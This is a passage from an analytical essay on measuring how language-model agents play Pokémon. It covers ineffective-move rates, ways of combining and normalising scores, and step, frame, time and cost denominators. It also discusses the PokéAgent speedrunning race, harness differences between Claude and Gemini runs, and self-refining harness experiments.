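Levels, tiles and species show what an agent has accumulated, but not how it plays from step to step. *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 114 short tasks in the 3D game Pokémon Legends: Z-A and reports the ineffective move rate, the percentage of steps with movement commands in which the character didn't change position. The rate is high if the character keeps walking into a wall. The program that calculates it reads the game's memory, but the agent sees only pictures.

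| Model | Tasks completed | Ineffective moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.5% | 31.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B completed almost the same share of tasks, but Qwen's share of ineffective moves was nearly twice as high. This suggests that they failed for different reasons, with Qwen having more trouble moving around. A low share of ineffective moves doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that walks in circles on open ground makes none. Among the methods for improving GPT-5.4 that Zhang and colleagues compared, AgentSquare had fewer ineffective moves than PromptBreeder (7.9% versus 13.8%) but also completed fewer tasks (39.7% versus 47.9%).

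The measure would need some adjustment for Pokémon Red, where a short press of a direction button may only turn the character. It also covers just one kind of wasted action. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of many small games, uses a broader "meaningful step ratio", the proportion of all actions that have a tangible effect on the game.

### Combining the measures

Evaluators with several measures may want to add them up. The following example is invented, including the total of 10,000 tiles. Each value in brackets is the agent's result divided by the maximum.

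| Measure | Maximum | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badges | 8 | 5 (0.625) | 3 (0.375) |
| Sum of team levels | 600 | 120 (0.20) | 180 (0.30) |
| Tiles visited | 10,000 | 3,000 (0.30) | 5,000 (0.50) |
| Species caught | 151 | 15 (0.10) | 30 (0.20) |

If all four measures have equal weight, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.34. If badges make up half the score and the other three measures share the rest equally, A wins 0.41 to 0.35. The ranking flips when the weight on badges passes about 35%, and nothing in the game determines whether that weight should be 30% or 40%.

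The result also depends on how the measures are scaled. Suppose the evaluator instead gives the best agent on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0. With equal weights, B now wins by 0.75 to 0.25, and giving badges half the weight produces only a tie. An agent's score under this method also depends on which other agents are in the comparison. *GVGAI-LLM* scales its game rewards by the lowest and highest values in its trials, then averages four measures with deliberately equal weights. This is simple and easy to interpret, but using equal weights is still a judgment about how much each measure matters.

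Another option is a geometric mean, which favours balanced results. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard score for Crafter, a small survival game with a fixed list of achievements:

score = exp((1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ln(1 + ρ_i)) − 1

Here ρ_i is the percentage of attempts in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*, and *N* is the number of achievements. Going from 0% to 10% on one achievement raises the score much more than going from 50% to 60%. The formula gives about 25 for invented agent A's percentages and about 33 for B's. B's lead grows because A did poorly on species.

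An evaluator can avoid weighting the measures by putting them in order of priority. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how AI agents treat each other, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) had nine models play separate copies of Pokémon Red. They arranged the final screens by number of badges, and then by the level of each agent's strongest Pokémon. Six agents had earned the first badge, and the other three had never left the starting region. Levels affected the order only among agents with the same number of badges.

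Team level works well as a tie-break, and ties are common. In *SpeedrunBench*, for instance, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge, so completion doesn't separate them. Still, a higher level doesn't show that one model plays better than another, because some agents had more opportunity to train their Pokémon. Cassel and colleagues gave their agents spending limits between $4 and $240, and five of the nine reached their limit before the 36-hour session ended.

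For most purposes, the four rows for A and B are more informative than any score calculated from them. A got further through the story, while B built a stronger team, explored more and caught twice as many species. B may have been stuck after the third badge, or it may have been following an instruction to fill the Pokédex. A reader who saw only a total would miss these differences and would not know to check which explanation is right.

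Few evaluations of language models in Pokémon publish levels, coverage and species together. Most report milestones with some measure of time or cost. The fullest comparison is still by Pleines and colleagues, whose agents weren't language models. Outside Pokémon, *AgentOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of generated text adventures, gives a fuller profile. It separately reports game progress, the share of available objects an agent has picked up, the share of possible actions it has tried, how varied its recent actions are and how many tokens it has used.

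## Should progress be counted per step, button press, hour or dollar?

Two agents can reach the same badge with equally strong teams, one in an afternoon and the other in a month. To compare them fairly, evaluators usually pick a milestone and report how many steps, button presses, hours or dollars each agent used to reach it. A rate, such as badges per 1,000 steps, is less informative because it depends so much on where the run stopped. For example, Opus 4.5's badge rate would have fallen throughout the 112,000 steps it spent in the Cinnabar Mansion.

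### What the units count

| Unit | One unit is | An agent needs fewer if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Model step | One model decision | Many presses in each step |
| Button press | One press of a key | Direct routes and few wrong moves |
| Frame | One screen update, about 1/60 of a second of game time | Direct routes and quick battles |
| Wall-clock time | One second or hour of real time | A fast model and short reasoning |
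| Token | A word or piece of one, read or written by the model | Short prompts, short reasoning and few steps |
| Money | One dollar paid for running the model | A cheap model and few tokens |

Step counts depend on which replies an evaluator includes. Karten and colleagues count an action each time the agent sends button presses to the emulator. That definition excludes replies that only look something up in memory or plan a route, although these take time and tokens. Every turn counts in Hu's log, including the one in Professor Oak's laboratory where Fable 5 waited by sending an empty list of buttons.

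Steps also vary in how many button presses they contain. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, whereas Claude took 35,000 actions to play a small part of the game in early 2025. The skilled players in the study by Pleines and colleagues visited about 2,000 different tiles just to reach the city with the second gym. Many of GPT-5's steps must therefore have contained a series of presses.

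Counting presses removes most of this problem, but the evaluator needs a rule for held buttons. A character in Pokémon keeps walking for as long as the player holds a direction, so crossing a field could count as one press or twenty. Counting frames avoids this ambiguity, because a longer walk takes more frames however the presses are counted. Frame counts also don't depend on the speed of the computer, and they can be compared directly with those of speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible.

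Counting tokens and counting dollars can give very different results. In Pokémon battles that Karten and colleagues ran, MiniMax M2.5 wrote about 6,200 tokens per turn and GPT-5.2 about 4,300, and the two models read similar amounts, but a battle cost $0.12 with MiniMax and $1.25 with GPT-5.2. Unlike token counts, dollar figures go out of date when a provider changes its prices, but the dollar cost determines how many runs an evaluator can afford.

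### Pausing the game while the model thinks

The relationship between frames and hours depends on whether the game waits for the model. Suppose the model thinks for τ_i seconds before step *i*, and the step then takes f_i frames to play out at 60 frames per second. If the emulator freezes while the model thinks:

frames = Σ f_i

seconds of real time = Σ (τ_i + f_i ÷ 60)

If the game keeps running while the agent thinks, the second formula stays the same, but the number of frames is 60 times the number of seconds. For example, an agent might need 1,000 steps, with 10 seconds of thought and 2 seconds of play in each. In a game that freezes during thought, it uses 120,000 frames, or 33 minutes of game time, over 3 hours and 20 minutes of real time. In a game that keeps running, it uses 720,000 frames, because the game runs for the full 3 hours and 20 minutes.

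Frames and hours are equivalent measures if the game keeps running while the agent thinks, because thinking adds to both, but thinking adds only hours if the game is paused.

*Gemini 2.5* reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's two runs through Pokémon Blue in hours, to correct for differences in how long models take per action. The first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5. Both figures include the time the emulator was paused while Gemini was thinking, so the same play would have taken fewer hours on faster servers. Zhang also changed the harness during the first run and used a newer version of the model for the second, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from better play.

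Letting the game run while the agent thinks is fairly harmless in Pokémon. The game waits at menus and text boxes, and wild Pokémon attack only when the character moves, so a slow agent mostly just loses time. In Minecraft, however, a zombie can kill a character who is standing still.

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the game's speed matters. Four agents attempted eight survival tasks in Minecraft using screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. The game ran at normal, half or quarter speed, or only while the agent was acting. Pausing the game between actions reduced deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time across all the tasks. But no agent completed any task at any speed, so slow reactions were not the only problem.

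How much pausing the game seems to help depends on whether results are measured against real time or game time. Each run was limited to two hours of real time. The game advanced by 23 to 107 minutes when it kept running, but by only 3 to 19 minutes with pauses, because thinking used up most of the two hours. Agents in the paused runs therefore had much less game time in which to die.

| | Deaths per run, running | Deaths per run, paused | Deaths per game hour, running | Deaths per game hour, paused |
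|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.0 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's deaths per run fell by 72%, but its deaths per game hour fell by only 7%. (The fourth agent, GLM-5.3-flash, also died less often per run, but not per game hour.)

Pausing made a bigger difference when Xie and colleagues replaced the screenshots with text and let the agents move, mine and craft with simple commands. With pausing, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 51 to 81 out of 100, and the other three agents also improved. The exact numbers are uncertain because each task was run only once in each setting. Still, extra time to think seems most useful to an agent that can already see what is happening and carry out its decisions.

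If a game keeps running while the model generates its answer, the score therefore depends on both the quality of the agent's decisions and the speed of the model. Karten and colleagues saw this in the battle part of their competition, where some language-model agents switched to simpler methods when they were short of time, or lost because time ran out. The organisers later added a separate leaderboard with a much longer timer.

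### The PokéAgent speedrunning race

The clearest case of two denominators giving different results comes from the other part of that competition, a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald held in 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organisers ranked agents by the share of the 15 milestones they reached, then by time, then by number of actions. According to the rules on the PokéAgent Challenge website, the organisers originally asked for details of each harness to calculate an adjusted score, but after feedback from participants they based the ranking on raw performance alone.

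These were the first five of the six teams that finished, out of 22 with valid entries:

| Place | Team | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heatz | Model-written scripts turned into a trained network | 40:13 |
| 2 | Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| 3 | anthonys | Language model with pathfinding | 1:29:17 |
| 4 | Evelord | Language model in a harness | Between third and fifth |
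| 5 | Deepest | Language model with vision and tools | 2:04:29 |

Karten and colleagues label the remaining line in their chart of finishers "PokéAgent Simple Baseline", so the sixth entry may have been close to the organisers' starter code.

Heatz won by a wide margin in time but used 1,608 steps. Deepest finished fifth but used only 649 steps, the fewest of any finisher, and received a judges' award for efficiency. Dividing time by steps gives about 1.5 seconds per step for Heatz and 11.5 for Deepest, nearly eight times as long.

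Deepest's agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash during play, normally with up to 512 tokens of reasoning and up to 2,048 for difficult decisions. A pathfinding tool worked out routes across the tiles the agent had already seen, and a guidebook listed what to do at each milestone, such as choosing the water Pokémon Mudkip to prepare for a gym leader who uses rock Pokémon. The pathfinder probably helped keep the step count low, since one decision about where to go could produce many moves. The step count doesn't establish that Deepest took a more direct route. The frame count doesn't either, because the game kept running while the agent was thinking. A count of button presses would be more useful here.

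Heatz, the entry of Junik Bae, used a language model mainly before the race. The method, called Scripted Policy Distillation, has three stages:

1. A language model splits the route into subgoals and writes a short test for each, a piece of code that returns True once the agent has achieved it.
2. For each subgoal, the model writes a script that chooses actions. The script plays until the test succeeds or time runs out. If it fails, the model reads a log of what happened and rewrites the script or the subgoal. Scripts can also ask a small vision model about the screen.
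3. A neural network learns to imitate the successful scripts and then improves through reinforcement learning. At first it follows the script's choice in 10% of cases, and this share gradually falls to zero.

The scripts gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point than random button presses, which would rarely reach the gym. The network then found improvements that weren't in the scripts, including shorter routes, ways to avoid unnecessary battles and quicker use of menus. It also ran faster than the scripts. Another reason to train a network was that the rules required the final action to come from one.

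The official time covers only the finished agent's run. It leaves out the attempts in which the model debugged its scripts and the network practised, just as human speedrunners' times leave out their practice. Deepest did no training, so it might well have beaten Heatz on the total computing needed to produce one successful run, but Karten and colleagues don't report the training compute that would settle this.

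The Hamburg team also trained its agent in advance, as team member Urdu recounts in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025). The team tried subtracting points for each step, which could encourage speed, but the agent fell back on safe behaviour and stopped making progress. The team therefore kept only positive rewards.

Heatz finished in about half the average human player's time of 1:22:05, but took 2.2 times as long as the best speedrunner, who needed 18 minutes. The Hamburg agent was about seven minutes faster than the average player, and anthonys, the fastest entry with a language model making decisions during play, was about seven minutes slower.

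In the organisers' own tests with the same harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, sooner than Gemini 3 Pro, but used more actions. The ranking again depends on whether time or actions are counted.

### Speed after everyone finishes

All six finishers scored 100% for completion, so only speed or efficiency could separate them. This will happen more often as models improve. In *SpeedrunBench*, published in October 2026, three models beat Brock in Pokémon Blue using the same harness and their highest reasoning settings. A fourth, Kimi K3, got stuck around the point where Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex. The results are in frames, which I have converted to game time at 60 frames per second:

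| | Frames to first badge | Game time | Multiple of human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | About 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

Grok took three times as many frames as Opus 5 to reach the same badge. The record may not be the fastest possible time to Brock, because the player who set it was trying to finish the whole game quickly.

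Once a model reaches 100% completion, that measure can't show whether the next model has improved. Speed has a limit too, but nobody knows where it is. To prove that a time is unbeatable, someone would have to show that every possible run takes at least that many frames, or check every route through the game. Until then, a record only shows that the best possible time is no slower. Agents can still get much faster before they reach the human record, and possibly faster still after that.

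Speed also measures how well an agent chooses what to skip, which completion doesn't. An agent can finish the game by trying every door and fighting everyone it meets, but it can't finish quickly that way. However, timing an agent only to the first badge can favour bad planning. An agent that stops to catch and train extra Pokémon will take longer to earn that badge, but the stronger team might save it days at a later gym.

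It's also not entirely clear whether these frame counts include thinking time. *SpeedrunBench* defines its games so that each action advances them by one frame, which would mean that thinking uses no frames. But elsewhere it describes agents choosing actions "while the game runs", which would mean that frames pass while they think. If so, some of Grok's deficit could come from slower responses rather than a worse route.

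### When the size of a step changes

Comparisons can also be unreliable within one project. Anthropic's Claude models played Pokémon Red on the same livestream for over a year, and viewers compared them by steps. For Opus 4.7, Hershey allowed longer sequences of button presses per step. The model could also press A several times per step in conversations and menus. This saved steps in places like Victory Road, where it had to escape from many wild Pokémon.

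An agent that has to walk 20 tiles and then read 10 lines of dialogue needs 30 steps and 30 presses if it can press one button per step. If it can queue ten presses per step, it needs only three steps. But if somebody blocks the character's path, so that eight of the queued presses do nothing and the agent has to repeat them in an extra step, it uses four steps and 38 presses. That is 87% fewer steps than with single presses, but 27% more presses.

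Opus 4.7 may similarly have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to reach the same places, even where it needed fewer steps. The new format doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop in steps, because a model has to predict what will happen several moves ahead to use a long queue well. Opus 4.6 might have used the same freedom to make longer mistakes. Running Opus 4.6 with the new format would test this. Opus 4.7 also finished the game, while Opus 4.6 never got out of Victory Road, and that comparison doesn't depend on what counts as a step.

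### A worked comparison

Three hypothetical agents beat Brock in a game that pauses while they think. At each step, Agent A thinks for a minute and queues 12 presses. Agent B thinks for 10 seconds and queues two. Agent C, a small and cheap model, thinks for two seconds and queues three, but often goes the wrong way. Every press takes 24 frames, as it did for the agent Pleines and colleagues trained. The lowest value in each row is in bold.

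| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | **400** | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Button presses | 4,800 | **4,000** | 9,000 |
| Frames, game paused | 115,200 | **96,000** | 216,000 |
| Wall-clock time | 7 h 12 min | 6 h | **2 h 40 min** |
| Tokens | **8 million** | 20 million | 15 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $4 | $0.50 |
| Total cost | $40 | $80 | **$7.50** |

Each agent ranks first on two of the six measures. If the game kept running and the agents played the same way, their frame counts would be about 1.56 million, 1.30 million and 0.58 million, and C would replace B in first place.

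B found the most direct route, so it is the best choice for someone studying navigation. Someone paying for 50 runs would probably prefer C. A's low step count is the hardest to interpret because it depends heavily on how many presses the harness allows per step. Steps are a reasonable measure when the harness and its press limit stay the same. Otherwise, evaluators should log presses, frames, time and tokens at each milestone, since they can't work these out later from the step count.

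## How far have agents got, and how much was the harness?

Since language models began to play Pokémon, developers have made much bigger changes to their harnesses than adjusting the number of presses allowed per step. In February 2025 the best public result was three badges. By that November, Gemini models had finished three games, and in June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished one from screenshots alone. The models improved a great deal over those 16 months, but so did the software around them, so a list of results is hard to interpret without knowing what help each agent had.

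### The record of full-game runs

| Agent | Game | Date | Outcome | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | February 2025 | Three badges | Location, walkable tiles, pathfinder, stored notes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | May 2025 | Finished | Tile data, text map, critic, ready-made agents for routes and boulder puzzles |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | Finished | Location, party data, tile colours, notepad, goal tracker, a map it built itself |
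| Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | August 2025 | Finished | Game data, tools for writing its own programs and agents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | November 2025 | Finished | Much the same as for Yellow Legacy |
| Gemini | Blue | About March 2026 | Finished | A thinner harness, but it could write its own route-finding code |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Finished | Walkable tiles marked, zoom tool, stored screenshots |
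| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | June 2026 | Finished | Screenshots, with no maps or game data |
| Jev (not a language model) | Red | September 2026 | Finished | Lists of options, a guide, coaching from Claude Opus 5 |

Eight of these nine runs ended with a finished game, so the outcomes barely separate them. The help varies far more.

Gemini's first win relied on some of the most elaborate software, including Zhang's ready-made agents for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles. The Decoder points out that Gemini chose when to call them.

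*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten et al.) cites an August 2025 TechRadar report. According to its headline, GPT-5 finished Red in half the time the previous ChatGPT model took, so an earlier OpenAI model had evidently finished it too. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash followed with wins in Crystal and Emerald by early 2026.

Starting with Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, Zhang stopped supplying specialist agents and instead gave Gemini general tools for running code, keeping notes and defining its own agents. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues, including Zhang, describe what Gemini built with these tools, such as a battle adviser that it kept rewriting while it fought the Elite Four. Gemini reached the champion four times and won the fourth time. In their summary of the Crystal run, they claim that Gemini lost no battles, but in their fuller account they limit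 this claim to the end of the game.

Self-made tools could also backfire. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini tried to fly to a power plant, which is not a place the player can fly to, and wrote a tool to navigate the menu of destinations. The harness ran the tool only if the list of buttons in Gemini's reply included a particular word. Gemini put "Down" there instead, so the harness pressed Down, and Gemini mistook this for the tool's output. It sent the same reply 842 times in a loop that lasted 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours.

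Later harnesses mostly offered less. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again after Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made agents and the data on which tiles are walkable. Hershey's changes for Claude are harder to classify because he removed some features and added others. Over time he removed a critic, some hints about how to read the screen and some general advice, but for Opus 4.7 he then added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots. Earlier models had been stuck in the Victory Road cave because they had trouble with its switches. Opus 4.7 could see those switches without the zoom tool, so the tool probably wasn't decisive.

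The Fable 5 run had the least help of all. Anthropic says the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra game data, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helper tools. The announcement includes a time-lapse video but no step count, cost or number of attempts, and Hu's outside replication covers only the opening.

If a model does better with more help, either the model or the help could be responsible, but if a newer model does as well or better with less help, the harness can't be the reason. Luck or a better memory of the walkthrough still could be, but the shift from Gemini's 2025 run on Blue to Fable 5's run on FireRed is good evidence that the models themselves got better at playing Pokémon.

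### Claude against Gemini in 2025

Nobody could draw such a conclusion in the spring of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were playing on rival livestreams. The April essay *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares them in detail. Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, announced Gemini's lead but added that the next best model had played "with a different agent harness".

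That caveat covers a lot. Both harnesses supplied advice in the prompt, screenshots with extra markings, facts from the game's memory, a way to save notes, a pathfinding tool and a critic. But the versions differed:

- **Screen and map:** Gemini's screenshots had more detailed labels, and Gemini also got a map in text form. Both models were bad at reading Pokémon screens, so this was a real advantage.
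- **Pathfinding:** Claude could name a tile on the screen and the software would walk there. Gemini's pathfinder was another copy of Gemini, with instructions to work through a standard search method in its head.
- **Changes during the run:** Zhang added Gemini's pathfinder on April 14, in the middle of the run, and with it Gemini got through a maze in the Team Rocket hideout. Hershey had done similar work on Claude's harness, but before the livestream began.

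The essay calls Claude's pathfinding tool arguably better than Gemini's. One commenter disagrees, because Claude's tool reached only tiles on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across any map it had already explored. The commenter seems right, at least about mazes the agent has already explored, because the hard part of a maze is knowing which way to go around the walls, and a tool limited to the screen leaves that to the model.

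Even the action counts were unreliable. The counter on Gemini's stream missed actions during roughly the first 48 hours, and Zhang never corrected it because he couldn't tell how many it had missed.

A bit of algebra shows what was lacking. Write *P*(*m*, *h*) for the progress of model *m* in harness *h* on some fixed budget. The livestreams gave two values, and their difference splits into two parts:

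*P*(Gemini, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Hershey) = [*P*(Gemini, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Zhang)] + [*P*(Claude, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Hershey)]

The first bracket compares the models within Zhang's harness, and the second compares the harnesses using Claude in both. Calculating either one requires a run of Claude in Zhang's harness, which nobody had. Without it, the total difference could come entirely from the model or entirely from the harness. One could also divide the total using a run of Gemini in Hershey's harness, but that might give a different answer because a harness can suit one model better than another.

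Zhang attributed Gemini's success to its harness ("Better framework, in my opinion") and asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark. A friend of the essay's author tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a single harness and found fairly subtle differences. Gemini was somewhat better at recognising objects and clearly better at drawing a map, while Claude gave up on hopeless objectives sooner. Without a refined harness, all of the models had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game starts. The testing was informal, but it suggests that the harness accounted for a large part of Gemini's lead.

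Running both models in both harnesses would have been slow. The essay estimates that a rigorous test needs at least ten full playthroughs because results vary so much between runs, and that this might take a year, by which time new models would be out.

### The five parts of a harness

To make such differences explicit, Karten and colleagues describe every Pokémon system by five properties, which they write as (*S*, *T*, *M*, *F*, Φ):

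- **State representation (*S*):** what the model receives about the game, from a bare picture to a full list of characters and items.
- **Tools (*T*):** what it can do besides pressing buttons, such as asking for a route.
- **Memory (*M*):** how information survives once it has dropped out of the working text.
- **Feedback (*F*):** whether anything checks the agent's decisions and tells it when they went wrong.
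- **Fine-tuning (Φ):** whether anyone trained the model further for this task.

This is how they classify the best-known systems as of about mid-2025, together with coding agents and their own harness:

| System | State, besides the screenshot | Tools | Memory | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, party | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base | None beyond seeing the result |
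| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, party, money, tile colours | Buttons, self-built minimap | Goal tracker, notepad | Varied |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Object positions, tile properties, where it can walk | Self-made tools, code, pathfinder agent | Notepad, map markers, mental map | Varied |
| Coding agents | Map, party, bag | Game state, buttons, pathfinding | The model's context window | None beyond seeing the result |
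| PokéAgent | Map, party, bag | Pathfinding, memory, progress summaries, reflection | Knowledge base, recent actions | Several agents that review the play |

The table has no column for fine-tuning because none of these systems used it. The teams that won the PokéAgent race trained their agents, which is one reason their times aren't comparable with these systems' results.

Harness features that look minor in the table can matter a lot. Claude's harness marked which tiles it could walk on, while GPT's gave the colours of tiles, so the model had to work out which colours meant a wall. With a pathfinder, a model can make a single request instead of a series of these judgements. An agent with both aids could read the screen quite poorly and still cross a town.

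The classification is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't fit its own examples perfectly. Karten and colleagues describe the public systems as loops with no explicit way of evaluating their own decisions, and contrast them with PokéAgent's critic. Yet according to the April 2025 essay, Claude's and Gemini's harnesses both had a critic months before the competition opened. The Gemini row also lists both a pathfinder agent and self-made tools, but Zhang's first harness relied on ready-made agents, and Gemini began building its own only in Yellow Legacy. A dated list of the five properties for each run would be better than a single row for a system that its developer keeps changing.

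### Five models in one harness

Fixing all five properties makes it possible to compare models. Karten and colleagues ran five frontier models in the PokéAgent harness on the route to the first badge in Emerald. The harness's central agent keeps a plan for the route and calls on helpers for battles, gym puzzles, reflection and checking objectives.

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 fell between Claude and the Gemini models in both time and cost.

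With the same harness, one model took between 2.7 and 8.6 times as long as another. The harness alone can't explain that gap, but the game kept running while the models thought, so part of it may come from slower replies rather than worse decisions. Developers also improve a harness's prompts and tools by watching particular models fail, so it may suit those models best. Checking this would require repeating the comparison in another team's harness to see whether the models rank in the same order.

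The organisers tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which use the same frontier models. The agents received the map, the party and the bag, as the PokéAgent harness does, and a pathfinding tool. Karten and colleagues found them impressive at first, but the agents misjudged their progress and lost coherence over the thousands of decisions on the route.

Poor perception is unlikely to be the main reason the coding agents did worse than PokéAgent, since they had much the same view of the game and could also ask for routes. The obvious remaining differences are in memory and feedback. PokéAgent had a lasting store of facts and a separate agent that verified objectives, while the coding agents relied on the context window. Nobody added these features to a coding agent one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

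### The Continual Harness experiment

Zhang improved his harness by watching Gemini play, spotting what went wrong and rewriting the prompts and tools. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues gave that job to a model. They compared three kinds of harness:

- **Minimal:** the screenshots, text map, buttons and generic prompt mentioned earlier, with no lasting notes, helper agents or saved routines.
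- **Self-refining:** the same interface at the start, plus tools with which the model can change its own prompt, helper agents, skills and memory. A skill here is a reusable routine, often a short program.
- **Expert:** helper agents, pathfinding, a chart of type advantages, a damage calculator and a list of objectives, all prepared by people.

In the self-refining harness, the agent plays for a fixed number of steps. Then the same model, acting as a Refiner, reads the recent log for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or no progress towards an objective. It rewrites the prompt, edits or deletes helper agents, turns successful sequences into skills, repairs code that crashed and updates the memory. The agent then continues from the same place in the game.

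Most methods for improving prompts restart the task after each edit, so an agent may never reach the problems that occur late in a game or learn to fix them. Here the game never restarts within a run.

There were three versions of the self-refining harness. One started from scratch. The other two inherited the skills, helpers and memory of an earlier successful run, and either kept refining them or left them frozen. Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite in runs of 24 hours on Emerald, with at least three runs per combination. These are the median shares of the 31 milestones up to the third badge, with the cost of the model:

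| Model | Minimal | Self-refining, from scratch | Self-refining, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 | 96–100%, $110–140 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | Varied widely | 80%, $42 if still refining; varied widely if frozen |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, at similar or higher cost | 3–13%, at similar or higher cost |

For Pro, the benefit is almost entirely a cost reduction of about 40%, since the difference between 98% and 100% is less than one milestone. Pro came close to the end of the list with both harnesses, so the experiment can't show whether refinement would get it further in a longer part of the game. The costs for the inherited versions also appear to leave out the earlier run that produced the harness. Adding another $130 for that run would roughly double them, though it could be spread over many later runs.

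With Flash, the version that inherited a harness and kept refining it cost 40% more than the minimal version. Its small lead is hard to distinguish from chance with so few runs.

Flash-Lite did worse with every version. It has to diagnose its own failures and write its own tools, and a model that plays badly may also be bad at this. Bad instructions then stay in its prompt and make the next stretch harder. Or editing may have used up time that the agent needed for playing. Karten and colleagues always used the same model as player and Refiner. Letting Pro refine the harness while Flash-Lite played would help separate the two explanations.

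These results also show why the 2025 comparison had no single answer. The gap between two models depends on the harness. Pro leads Flash-Lite by 78 percentage points in the minimal harness and by between 87 and 97 in the self-refining one. The same harness can also help one model and hurt another.

Much of the saving came from navigation. Karten and colleagues compared the best tenth of Pro's navigation skills with the shortest possible routes. At first the skills' routes were nearly 50% longer than necessary, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. The agent in the minimal harness had no such skills, so it had to work out each route from scratch. The Refiner also wrote many skills that the agent never used.

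Karten and colleagues say that the self-refining harness closes most of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses, measured up to the second badge in Emerald and the third in Red. The expert harness still needed fewer presses, mainly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in battles that required planning over several turns.

However, the paper's account of the Red runs is inconsistent. The main text says the version that inherited a harness and kept refining it beat the from-scratch version at every milestone, but the appendix says it fell behind the from-scratch version and then behind even the minimal harness. The appendix also says the agents nearly stopped using helper agents, and that only about 6% of their few calls went to inherited ones. On Emerald, the share was 100%. The Emerald results therefore seem the safer basis for claiming that a harness can be passed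 on from one run to the next.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, also compares five harness configurations in 24-hour runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harnesses that developed during play were at least as efficient as the expert harness up to about 80% completion. An inherited harness sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but frozen harnesses performed worse as the game became harder. This makes sense because a harness built from past problems may not help with new ones.

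The thesis is more favourable to self-refinement than *Continual Harness*, which reports a remaining gap to the expert. The thesis presents the PokéAgent speedrunning benchmark as one of its own contributions, so it comes from the same project and isn't independent confirmation. The two works may also share some runs. Both report that a strong model can replace much of the work of a human harness builder in the early part of Emerald.

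Karten and colleagues also extended the idea to the fifth property, fine-tuning. They had Gemma 4, a smaller open model, play Red in a self-refining harness for 256 steps at a time. After each stretch, a second model scored its decisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better answers where it had played poorly, and Gemma trained on those answers before continuing from its saved position. Five runs advanced through several milestones, whereas the untrained model made no progress. But the published chart shows only the runs that advanced. Each run also continued one game throughout training, so the results don't establish how the final model would do from a fresh start.

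### Why did models without a harness score zero?

In March 2026, Karten and colleagues reported that frontier models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route to the first badge. The models wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. But two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 98% of a longer route with a harness described as minimal, and in June Fable 5 finished an entire game from screenshots.

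Part of the explanation is that "minimal" and "without a harness" don't mean the same thing. The minimal harness in *Continual Harness* included a text map, which the software builds from the emulator's memory. Each character in it stands for a tile:

- a full stop for ground the character can walk on
- a hash sign for a wall
- a question mark for something to interact with, such as a sign
- an N for a person

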